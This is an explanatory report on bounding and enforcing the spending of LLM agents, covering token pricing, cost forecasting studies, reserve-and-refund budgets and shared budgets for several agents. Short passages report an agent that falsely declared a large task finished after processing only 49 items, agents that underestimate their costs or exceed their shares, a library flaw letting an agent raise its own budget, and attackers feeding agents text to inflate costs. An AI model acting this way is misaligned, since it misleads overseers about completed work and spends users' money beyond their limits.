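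λ-RLM handles tasks about pairs in a way that would suit the inbox plan. The model labels the items in each piece of text, and ordinary code then finds the matching pairs, which costs almost nothing. This was the kind of task on which λ-RLM gained the most accuracy, 28.6 percentage points. An inbox plan that asked the model for a subject label for each message and grouped equal labels with ordinary code would make N calls instead of N(N+1)/2. For 5,000 messages the ceiling would fall from about $112,500 to $45. The result might be worse, since separate calls could give two messages about the same matter different labels. But a reviewer who has the formula can see that the comparisons account for nearly all of the cost, and can ask the agent to do without them.

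### Do plan verifiers check cost?

Soteria, which uses an automated prover to check an agent's plan before the run, does not compute a cost formula. The costs that He and colleagues report are measurements. On an airline customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini cost an average of 12.5 cents per task with Soteria and 3.1 cents without any checks, partly because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On a set of long office tasks that need only one plan each, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 43 cents with Soteria and 97 cents without it, because the plan reduced wasted steps.

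Soteria's plans would be fairly easy to check for resource use. A plan is a set of steps, each with at most one action, and the prover rejects any plan that can return to an earlier step. A plan with eight steps therefore takes at most eight actions, unless an action starts a smaller plan or repeats a tool call for every item in a list. In those cases the bound would also depend on the smaller plan's limit or the length of the list.

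To check that one call comes before another, the prover already keeps a counter that goes up by one with each action, and a log of the calls to each tool that a rule mentions. It could also check that the counter is at most 20 when the plan ends, or that the log of emails has at most 50 entries, by a single comparison. To check a limit in dollars, it could add the tool's maximum price to a second counter at each call.

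Such a limit would apply to the run only if the agent kept to the plan. In Soteria's usual mode, the model that carries out the plan treats it as guidance and may make other tool calls that no rule forbids. A stricter mode blocks every tool call that the plan doesn't allow at that point. But the model still uses tokens to generate each blocked call, read the error message and try again, and the plan's text doesn't include those tokens.

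## Why the cost of a model call or tool call is hard to bound

Every dollar figure for the inbox plan so far assumes that a model call costs at most $0.009. The plan's text fixes the number of calls, but the cost of each call depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Most of that text doesn't exist yet when the reviewer approves the plan.

### What the provider charges for

The $0.009 covers input tokens at $2 per million and output tokens at $10 per million.

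Callers pay for some output tokens they never see. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers are charged for this hidden text. An answer on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a 300-token reply that took 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The customer pays $0.033 for about 3,300 output tokens, while the visible reply alone would cost $0.003. Anthropic's models return either a summary of their reasoning or none of it, but according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, customers pay for the full reasoning and not the summary, so they cannot check the bill from the text they receive.

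If a request begins with text the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse the cached work and charge less for those tokens. The discount depends on whether the text is still in the cache when the request arrives, so a sound upper bound has to be calculated without it.

| Tokens | Price | What the caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | input price | count them before sending and refuse a request that is too long |
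| Cached input | discounted input price | limit them as part of the input, at the full price |
| Reasoning | output price | cap them together with the reply |
| Reply | output price | cap them together with the reasoning |

The caller can count the input tokens before sending a request, and OpenAI offers a service that returns the exact number. To limit the output, the caller includes a maximum in the request, and the provider stops the model when it reaches that maximum. In OpenAI's interface, the maximum covers the reasoning and the reply together, according to a forum answer titled *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. Anthropic's maximum works the same way. Anthropic also has a separate setting for the amount of reasoning, but its *Extended thinking* calls this setting "a target rather than a strict cap", so a reviewer should look for the overall maximum.

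A low limit on output tokens can waste money. If a reasoning model uses all 500 allowed tokens before it starts its reply, the caller gets no answer and still pays up to $0.009.

### A loop that resends its history

In the usual agent loop, the model keeps no state between calls, so the system resends the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes each turn's input as all the previous history plus the new message.

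Suppose the first call reads b tokens and each round adds a tokens to the conversation, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The second call then reads b + a tokens, the third reads b + 2a, and the n-th reads b + (n − 1)a. Added together, n calls read

nb + a × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The same fraction that counts pairs of messages in the inbox plan also counts pairs of rounds here, because each round rereads what every earlier round added.

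If 20 rounds start with 2,000 tokens and each adds 3,000 (a 500-token reply and a 2,500-token tool result), the total input is 40,000 + 3,000 × 190 = 610,000 tokens, compared with the 40,000 expected from multiplying 20 by 2,000. The input costs $1.22 and the replies cost $0.10, for a total of $1.32, while twenty calls at the first call's price of $0.009 would cost $0.18. Liu's bound for λ_A uses a flat $0.01 per call, so it leaves out this growth. Doubling the number of rounds to 40 raises the input to 2.42 million tokens, nearly four times as much.

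Reasoning can make the history even longer. OpenAI's interface normally discards reasoning between steps, but according to the forum answer about limiting it, a caller who manages the history has to keep the reasoning that led to a tool call when returning the tool's result. If each round leaves 1,000 tokens of reasoning in the conversation, the model reads 800,000 tokens over the 20 rounds.

Caching lowers the price of rereading but doesn't stop the growth. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price, storing them is free, and every reread comes from the cache. In the 20 rounds, only 59,000 tokens then cost the full price and the other 551,000 cost the lower price, so the input costs about $0.23. With 100 rounds it costs about $3.55, of which $2.95 is for rereading.

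Agents can avoid much of the rereading by requesting several tool results at once. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares runs whose conversations reached a similar size and finds that those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. If the agent in the example could request all 19 tool results in its first call, it would need only two calls and read 61,000 tokens, a tenth of the original total. This works only if no request depends on the result of an earlier one.

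The inbox plan avoids the problem because each call sends only one message or two summaries. An agent that summarised the same 50 messages in a single conversation would read about 3.2 million tokens, since it would reread all the earlier messages for each summary. The 50 summaries would cost up to $6.58, compared with $0.45 for separate calls. The two versions might look almost identical in a plan, so the reviewer needs to know whether each model call starts a new conversation.

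### The same task, run twice

The formula is exact if somebody knows a and n. In an open-ended loop, the model decides both as it goes along.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems from GitHub with tests that check the solution. Eight models, all from 2025, attempted each task four times. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Input accounted for most of the cost even with caching. In a closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, although cached tokens were the cheapest kind.

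In one study, some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy was highest at intermediate cost, and the expensive runs often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

Experts' ratings of a task's difficulty were a poor predictor of how many tokens it would use. Of the tasks they expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

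In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) reports a much smaller spread of 1.34 between repeated runs. Smékal ran one model, Kimi K3, on five SWE-bench tasks, with twelve versions of each task description and three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated each combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs.

The figures 30, 2 and 1.34 measure different things. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation. If a typical run costs $1 and the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The most expensive of four such runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to Bai and colleagues' average.

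The 30-fold difference is the largest among 4,000 sets of four runs, one set for each of eight models on each of 500 tasks. If every task varied as little as Smékal's five, a difference that large would practically never occur, even among 4,000 sets. Kimi K3 solved four of his tasks at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86% of the time, and he stopped any run that reached 120 turns or $4. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, included 100 tasks that none of the eight models solved, and found that the most expensive tasks also varied most from run to run. A reviewer can therefore expect a familiar kind of task to cost within a factor of two or so of the last run, but can't treat that as a limit.

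*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times on a cleaner and a messier version of the same code, and concluded that a 10% difference on a single task may be noise. Narrower jobs, such as reviewing proposed code changes, are more predictable. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), differences between the code changes accounted for over 94% of the variation in cost for two of the three models, and about 70% for the third. The rest came from chance differences between runs.

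The studies also differ on which tokens cost the most. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. He warns that this split depends on prices and the cache hit rate, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

### Forecasting the cost

Bai and colleagues found that coding agents were poor at predicting their own token use. Each agent made its estimate before starting a repair, when it could look through the code and run commands but not attempt the repair. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation in token use. Every model also underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting a task's token use cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

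A trial run predicts cost better than the agent's own estimate does. Smékal used four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and the reasoning effort, then predicted the cost of the fifth. Without any measurement of the new task, the typical error was 161%. One trial run, which cost $0.11, reduced it to 36%, and ten reduced it only to 25%. To cover the true average cost in 90% of cases, he had to multiply a prediction from one trial by 1.9. That is a sensible way to choose a budget, but the average cost would still exceed it in one case in ten.

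Forecasts improve once a run is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a forecasting program on recorded agent runs and updated its prediction after every model call. The program describes each stretch of a run by its number of calls, the amount of text it adds to the conversation, and the tokens it uses beyond rereading its starting text. It can combine the figures for two consecutive stretches because every call in the second must reread what the first added. In the 20-round example, the first ten rounds add 30,000 tokens, and rereading them in the next ten calls accounts for 300,000 of the 610,000 tokens. The method gives the right total even if each round adds a different amount.

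On SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5.4, TokenCast's forecasts of token use were off by an average of 144,000 tokens before the run started and 80,000 when updated during the run. The median run used 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the software that ran the agent. Asking the agent for a forecast before the run was almost as accurate, with an average error of 152,000 tokens. Across all the models and kinds of task, TokenCast's forecasts before the run were slightly worse than those of the best competing method. Its advantage came from information gathered during the run, which a reviewer doesn't have when approving a plan.

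Ouyang and colleagues also produced ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time. Before a run started, TokenCast's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the agents' own ranges. After updates during the run, TokenCast's figure rose to 91.2%. But even an accurate 90% range misses the total in about one run in ten, so it isn't a sound bound.

### Does an agent know that it will overrun?

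Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can warn, as a person might, that they have used most of a budget with little progress. They recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of work: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software repairs from SWE-bench and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the model up to a point, told it how much it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would use or to state that it could not finish within the budget.

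In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. How well a model did the work was only weakly related to how well it judged the cost.

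Stopping each run at the model's first warning that it couldn't finish would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy on the simpler question of whether it could finish the puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, though, its estimated cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

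These results make an agent's own cost estimate a poor basis for a reviewer's approval. If an agent estimates that its plan will cost about $5, the actual cost is more likely to be higher than lower. Likewise, an agent that stops halfway and asks for a little more money to finish will probably need more than it asks for.

### What a tool call can start

A tool call can cost money in three ways. The tool may charge a fee, as a paid search service does. Its result is added to the conversation, and every later model call processes it again. The tool may also do other work that costs money, such as calling a model or starting another agent.

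The fee is usually on a price list, but the size of the result often isn't known in advance. Suppose the agent opens a 50,000-token file in the first of the 20 rounds, when a tool result is normally 2,500 tokens. The other 19 calls each read 47,500 extra tokens, which adds about $1.80 to a loop that would otherwise have cost $1.32. The plan would contain the same instruction to open a file in both cases.

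A tool can start work that costs far more than the loop that called it. If each of the 20 rounds starts another agent with the same loop, there are 21 loops at $1.32 each, for a total of $27.72. If each of those 20 agents also starts 20 agents, there are 421 loops, costing $555.72. A reviewer who reads only the first agent's plan would see 20 tool calls but not the other 420 loops, so a bound on cost has to include any work the tools can start.

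The price or token count of a call also leaves out the other resources the tool uses. Lin and colleagues separate the tokens an agent uses from the money, time and storage space that its actions commit. An agent managing a warehouse can place an order worth thousands of dollars with a 50-token reply.

Tool results may also come from people who want to run up the bill. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents against such attacks, cites a study that measured costs per query up to 658 times the usual amount. A cap on each call doesn't prevent this, because every call can stay within its cap while the total grows. The agent may also finish its task correctly, so checking the result won't reveal the attack. Any plan that reads text from outside, including the inbox plan, needs a limit on the total cost as well as on each call.

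According to Chen, Lyu and colleagues, the cost of a single model call has a reliable maximum only if the system counts the tokens in the complete request before sending it and the provider enforces the maximum on output. They also require the system to add up every call, including those that check the agent's work or recover from a failure. Separate limits apply to the number of calls, the size of each tool result and the time each call may take. All these limits must be outside the agent's control, and the bound fails if the provider miscounts.

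### What the $0.009 depends on

For the inbox plan, $0.009 per call is a sound bound only if the system enforces all of the following:

- The whole request, including the instructions and any tool descriptions, has at most 2,000 tokens.
- The model produces at most 500 tokens, including its reasoning.
- Each call starts a new conversation and has no access to tools.
- The system sends each request only once, or counts every retry as another call.
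- The plan can't switch to a more expensive model, and the prices are the highest that can apply to each kind of token, without any discount for caching.

The table shows how much the 50-message plan can cost if one of these conditions fails.

| Change to the plan | Cost of an affected call, at most | 50 messages, at most |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0.009 | $11.48 |
| each message can have up to 30,000 tokens | $0.065 | $14.28 |
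| every call can use 4,000 output tokens, to leave room for reasoning | $0.044 | $56.10 |
| the system retries a failed call up to four times and pays for each attempt | $0.045 | $57.38 |
| an agent with the 20-round loop writes each summary | $1.32 | $77.03 |

Long messages raise the total cost only a little because they affect only the 50 calls that write summaries. The comparison calls take the summaries as input, not the messages, and the output cap limits each summary to 500 tokens. Two summaries therefore take up at most 1,000 tokens, which leaves 1,000 for the instructions. Reasoning and retries affect all 1,275 calls, so they multiply the total cost.

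The cap on input also means that the system must handle messages that are too long. It can refuse them, cut them off, or split them into pieces and summarise each piece. Refusing leaves some messages out of the grouping, and cutting them off may lose the sentence that shows what a message is about. Splitting covers the whole message but adds calls that the formula N(N+1)/2 doesn't count. If the plan allows up to 20 pieces per message and one more call to combine them, summarising the 50 messages takes up to 1,050 calls instead of 50. The plan then costs at most $20.48, if the partial summaries are short enough to fit into one request.

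## Enforcing a spending budget on a running agent

The system that runs an agent can keep the total cost within a budget even if nobody can predict how many calls the agent will make. It needs a maximum cost for each call, such as the inbox plan's $0.009, and has to set that amount aside before sending the call.

### Reserve, call, refund

This function gives a plan a budget of $5, provided that every model call goes through it:

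```
balance = $5.00

call(prompt, text):
    reserve = the most that this call can cost
    if reserve > balance: refuse the call
    balance = balance − reserve
    (reply, cost) = model(prompt, text)
    balance = balance + (reserve − cost)
    return reply
```

A typical inbox call costs $0.001. The balance falls from $5.000 to $4.991 while the first call runs and rises to $4.999 when the reply arrives. After 4,992 such calls the balance is $0.008, and the system refuses the next call.

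The balance, the reserves for unfinished calls and the money already spent always add up to $5. The balance can't fall below zero, and no call costs more than its reserve, so no plan can spend more than $5, even one with an endless loop. Gas metering doesn't need refunds for most operations because their prices are known in advance, but the price of a model call depends on the length of the reply. Without refunds, the $5 would cover only 555 typical calls, whose actual cost is about 56 cents in total.

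Many systems instead add up the cost after each call and stop when the total reaches the cap. If the total is $4.999, the next call still goes ahead, so the inbox plan spends at most $5.008. But an agent with a long conversation might send 200,000 tokens and receive 20,000 in one call, which costs $0.60 at the same prices. If sixteen agents each start such a call just below the cap, they overspend by up to $9.60.

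Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap of this kind for agents that run on the company's servers. The system checks spending between requests, so a session with a cap of 50 cents may end up spending 53. The overshoot is at most one request for each agent working in parallel, and Anthropic advises customers to leave room for it.

A cap on rounds limits spending only if somebody knows the most that a round can cost.

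### A catalogue of overruns

In the single-author preprint *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of overspending from GitHub. Khan chose agent projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered a cost or token limit or had a report whose title mentioned a cost overrun. Searches for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates. Khan kept 110, from 21 projects and the years 2023 to 2026, and classified 63 as confirmed overruns that users had experienced, 28 as gaps that developers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature and 5 as borderline cases.

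Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users can't see properly | 22 |
| Growing prompts and conversations | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature, or a broken one | 12 |
| Agents that start other agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

In one case, software inserted an image into a prompt as text, which made the prompt 254,201 tokens long. In another, a component that monitored an agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days, and another user lost about $2,150, the largest loss. Every overrun Khan found had cost a user money before anyone stopped it, but a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a bug report.

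A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The two labellers agreed well on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a developer's statement or a feature request, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only 0.44 on the eight causes, so the counts in the table are rough. The second person did not check the separate grouping that produced the figure of 63.

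The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many runs stayed within their budgets. Khan also found likely cases in 12 of 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related keywords. But one person did all the labelling, and the result doesn't show what share of runs overspent.

### Testing the reservation

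Khan wrote Token Budgets, a library that reserves and refunds budget, and tested it with a two-cent budget on a retry loop modelled on one of the reports. Khan compared it with three systems that cap the number of rounds and two that add up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, and Token Budgets never did.

The 30 runs used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same reply every time, so they are close to one run repeated. Khan therefore did another 160 runs on two models, with more varied replies, and Token Budgets stayed within budget in all of them.

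The count of 30 out of 30 treats a tiny overshoot and a huge one alike. An earlier test with a budget of $0.0054 and the model Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the sizes:

| Method | Average spend | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, at most 5 rounds | $0.075 | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, at most 4 rounds | $0.049 | 908% |
| Adding up after each call | $0.009 | 168% |
| Token Budgets | $0 | 0% |

Adding up the cost after each call led to overspending by less than half a cent, which would hardly matter with a budget of $20. The caps on rounds did much worse, and their results depended on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the same CrewAI limit kept spending to $0.0043, within the budget. Token Budgets spent nothing because the reserve for the first call was larger than the budget, so the agent did no work.

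For a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same reserves also stayed within the two-cent budget in all 30 runs. The protection therefore comes from reserving part of the budget before each call, which any system can do. Khan tested only retry loops, and no outside organisation has reported results from using the library.

### How large the reserve must be

The reserve must cover the input and the longest possible reply. Khan's default method estimates the input from its length in bytes, doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, and adds the price of the maximum output. It typically reserves four to six times the real cost. For a single agent, this overestimate matters mainly near the end of the budget, because each refund returns the excess. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05, the system completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18, although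 almost a fifth of the budget was unspent.

Asking the provider for an exact token count lowers the reserve to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the real cost, but adds one to two seconds to each call. Reserving too little is worse because the agent can then overspend. A Python version with a cruder estimate exceeded its $0.0054 budget by 68% with Claude.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces count hidden reasoning toward the maximum output, so a reserve for the full maximum is still sound for their reasoning models. Khan excludes reasoning models in general from the guarantee, on the grounds that the maximum doesn't limit their hidden reasoning. The reserve can be very large, though, and Khan found reserves of 12 to 40 times the real cost in calls with long reasoning. If an interface has no maximum that includes reasoning, the reserve is a guess.

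The refund also relies on the provider to report token use correctly. Khan simulated providers that underreport it, with a budget of two cents and 1,000 sessions for each case. When the provider reported half the real use, 666 sessions overspent, and the average overrun was 14%. When it reported a fifth of it, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Comparing the balance with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%. A system that gives no refunds avoids the problem but stops the plan much earlier.

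### Several agents with one budget

Agents that track only their own spending can't enforce a shared budget. In an example from *Global Coherence* (2026), two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each counts only its own 6, which is within the limit, but together they spend 12.

Agents that share a balance can overspend it if each one checks it, waits for a reply and only then subtracts the cost. Khan ran three agents in parallel with a budget of $0.0006 and a cost of $0.00023 per call. In all 30 runs, the three agents checked the balance before any of them had paid, and together they spent $0.00069. Overspending stops if each agent checks the balance and subtracts a reserve in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. With this change, the system let one agent make its call and refused the other two, because the budget couldn't cover two reserves of $0.00031. A second agent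 could have made its call if it had waited for the unused part of the first agent's reserve to be refunded.

The alternative is to divide the budget in advance. When three agents had $0.0002 each, none could cover its reserve, so none made a call, but with a total of $0.001, all three did. Dividing the budget lets agents work without consulting each other, but one agent can't use money that another has left over.

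Khan's library divides a budget into pieces that a program can spend only once, like the diamonds in LFPL. It is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that copies a piece or uses it after handing it to another agent. The program must still check the amounts when it runs. *Concordat* (2026), which describes another library for agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative one.

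### Dividing a parent's budget

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out rules for agents that delegate work. Its motivating case is a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Under these rules, each agent receives a contract that states its task, its limits on tokens, money and time, and what counts as success. An agent may issue contracts to sub-agents, whose combined budgets must not exceed its own.

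The parent agent first reserves 10 to 15% of the budget for unexpected costs. It can then divide the rest among its sub-agents equally or in proportion to their expected work, or let them request money up to a maximum. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool.

Suppose the inbox plan for 50 messages has a budget of $13, and one agent writes the summaries while another makes the comparisons. The summaries cost at most $0.45 and the comparisons at most $11.03. The parent keeps back 10%, or $1.30, and divides the remaining $11.70 between the two agents.

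| Method | Summaries | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $5.85 | $5.85 |
| In proportion to the number of calls | $0.46 | $11.24 |

With equal shares, the second agent might run out of money after 650 of its 1,225 comparisons. But the first agent returns at least $5.40 before the second one starts. That money and the $1.30 bring the second agent's budget to $12.55, which is enough. If the two agents work at the same time, one may run out before the other returns anything.

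Ye and Tan tested limits on 70 programming problems, running each problem once with limits and once without. One agent wrote the code and another tested it.

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation | about 72,700 | about 3,200 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

Token use fell by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. The 50,000-token budget probably had little to do with this, since a typical limited run used far fewer tokens. The limited agents also had at most three rounds instead of six, and their prompts told them how much of the budget remained. The experiment can't separate these effects. Ye and Tan report that the difference in problems solved isn't statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the limits could still have caused a real loss. When they varied the time limit and the amount of reasoning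 on a set of logic puzzles, the success rate was 70% under the tightest limits and 86% under the loosest.

In another experiment, three agents worked in turn on 50 research topics, and Ye and Tan report that the parent never handed out more than its budget. The agents could still use more than their shares, because the system checks usage after each action. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

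### Calls whose outcome nobody knows

A refund is dangerous if a call fails without a clear answer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget for two payments, one each for agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The system assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the parent.
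4. B receives that share and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The agents have now made three payments, although each step seemed reasonable at the time. Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment service proves whether the payment happened. If no proof ever arrives, the system writes the money off. Waiting longer is not enough, because a late payment can arrive at any time. Each request also carries a unique number, so the service can recognise a repeated request and not pay twice. They checked the design with automated tools and by deliberately crashing processes, but not with a real agent.

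*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar rule for model calls. If a call was sent but its outcome is unclear, the system charges the full reserve. In the inbox plan, a call that times out would use $0.009 of the budget, whatever the provider later bills.

### When the money runs out

When a session reaches its spending cap, Anthropic's system pauses it and keeps its history and files. The session still accepts the results of tool calls that have already started, so its records are complete, but it takes no new instructions. If the customer raises the cap, the session resumes where it stopped.

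The reviewer should know exactly what the cap covers, because it may not limit total spending. When a customer resumes a session through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the earlier spending doesn't count towards the dollar cap. A session with a $5 cap can therefore cost $20 if somebody resumes it three times. Anthropic also applies the cap on a scheduled job to each run separately, so a nightly job with a $20 cap can cost $600 in a month.

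An agent that asks for more money should say how much it needs. Lin and colleagues found that agents usually underestimate this, but an agent running a plan with fixed loops can calculate it. With 100 messages, a $5 budget and typical prices, the inbox plan stops 58 comparisons short, and the agent can report that finishing will cost at most another $0.52.

Some systems try to get an answer before the budget runs out. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent receives an update each time it uses another tenth of its budget, and at nine tenths it is told to finish. If it doesn't respond, the system submits its latest output, which may not be its best. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) explores several lines of reasoning at once. If the budget is almost gone and none has produced an answer, the system picks the most promising line and makes the model answer from there.

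A forced answer is useful for a question with a single answer, as long as the system marks it as incomplete. It is less useful for the inbox plan, because a message that hasn't been compared with any others has no group. When the work consists of 40 separate tasks, as in Khan's trial, the 22 finished tasks keep their full value.

Unused budget doesn't show that the work is complete. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to process large sets of items. One agent concluded that its set of millions of items held only 49, answered those, and declared the task finished with nearly all its tokens left. When the experimenters removed the limit and repeated the runs that had hit it, some agents did much better and others did not.

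Unlike Ethereum, a system that stops an agent usually can't undo the agent's earlier actions, but it can reserve money for several actions together. Suppose an agent has $1,000 to book a trip, and the flight costs $600 and the hotel $450. If the system reserves money for one action at a time, it pays for the flight and then refuses the hotel. If it tries to reserve the full $1,050 first, it refuses the trip before spending anything. For this to work, the agent should look up both prices before it buys anything.

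### Refusing at the start or stopping midway

A system can refuse a plan at the start if its maximum cost exceeds the budget, as Kubernetes does with validation rules, instead of stopping it midway. The table compares the two approaches for the inbox plan with a $5 budget, assuming that each call actually costs $0.001.

| Messages | Cost, at most | Real cost of a full run | Refusing at the start | Stopping midway |
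|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.89 | $0.21 | finishes | finishes |
| 50 | $11.48 | $1.28 | refused | finishes |
| 99 | $44.55 | $4.95 | refused | finishes |
| 100 | $45.45 | $5.05 | refused | stops 58 comparisons short |
| 5,000 | about $112,500 | about $12,500 | refused | stops 8 summaries short of the first comparison |

Refusal at the start rejects every mailbox with more than 32 messages, although the budget would have covered 99. Stopping midway lets runs on mailboxes with 33 to 99 messages finish, but wastes almost $5 on the mailbox with 5,000. The loss can't exceed the budget, so a reviewer may accept it for a plan that only reads messages.

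A system can use both checks. It can refuse the plan for 5,000 messages at the start, because that plan would cost $1,250 even at $0.0001 per call. It can let the plan for 50 messages run with reservations.

A plan can also be adapted to the budget before it runs. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the strongest models a budget allows, then decides how they should work together. The system assumes that each call has 500 input tokens and that no reply will be longer than the longest in 50 sample tasks. A longer conversation or reply breaks these assumptions, so the system still needs reservations during the run to guarantee the budget.
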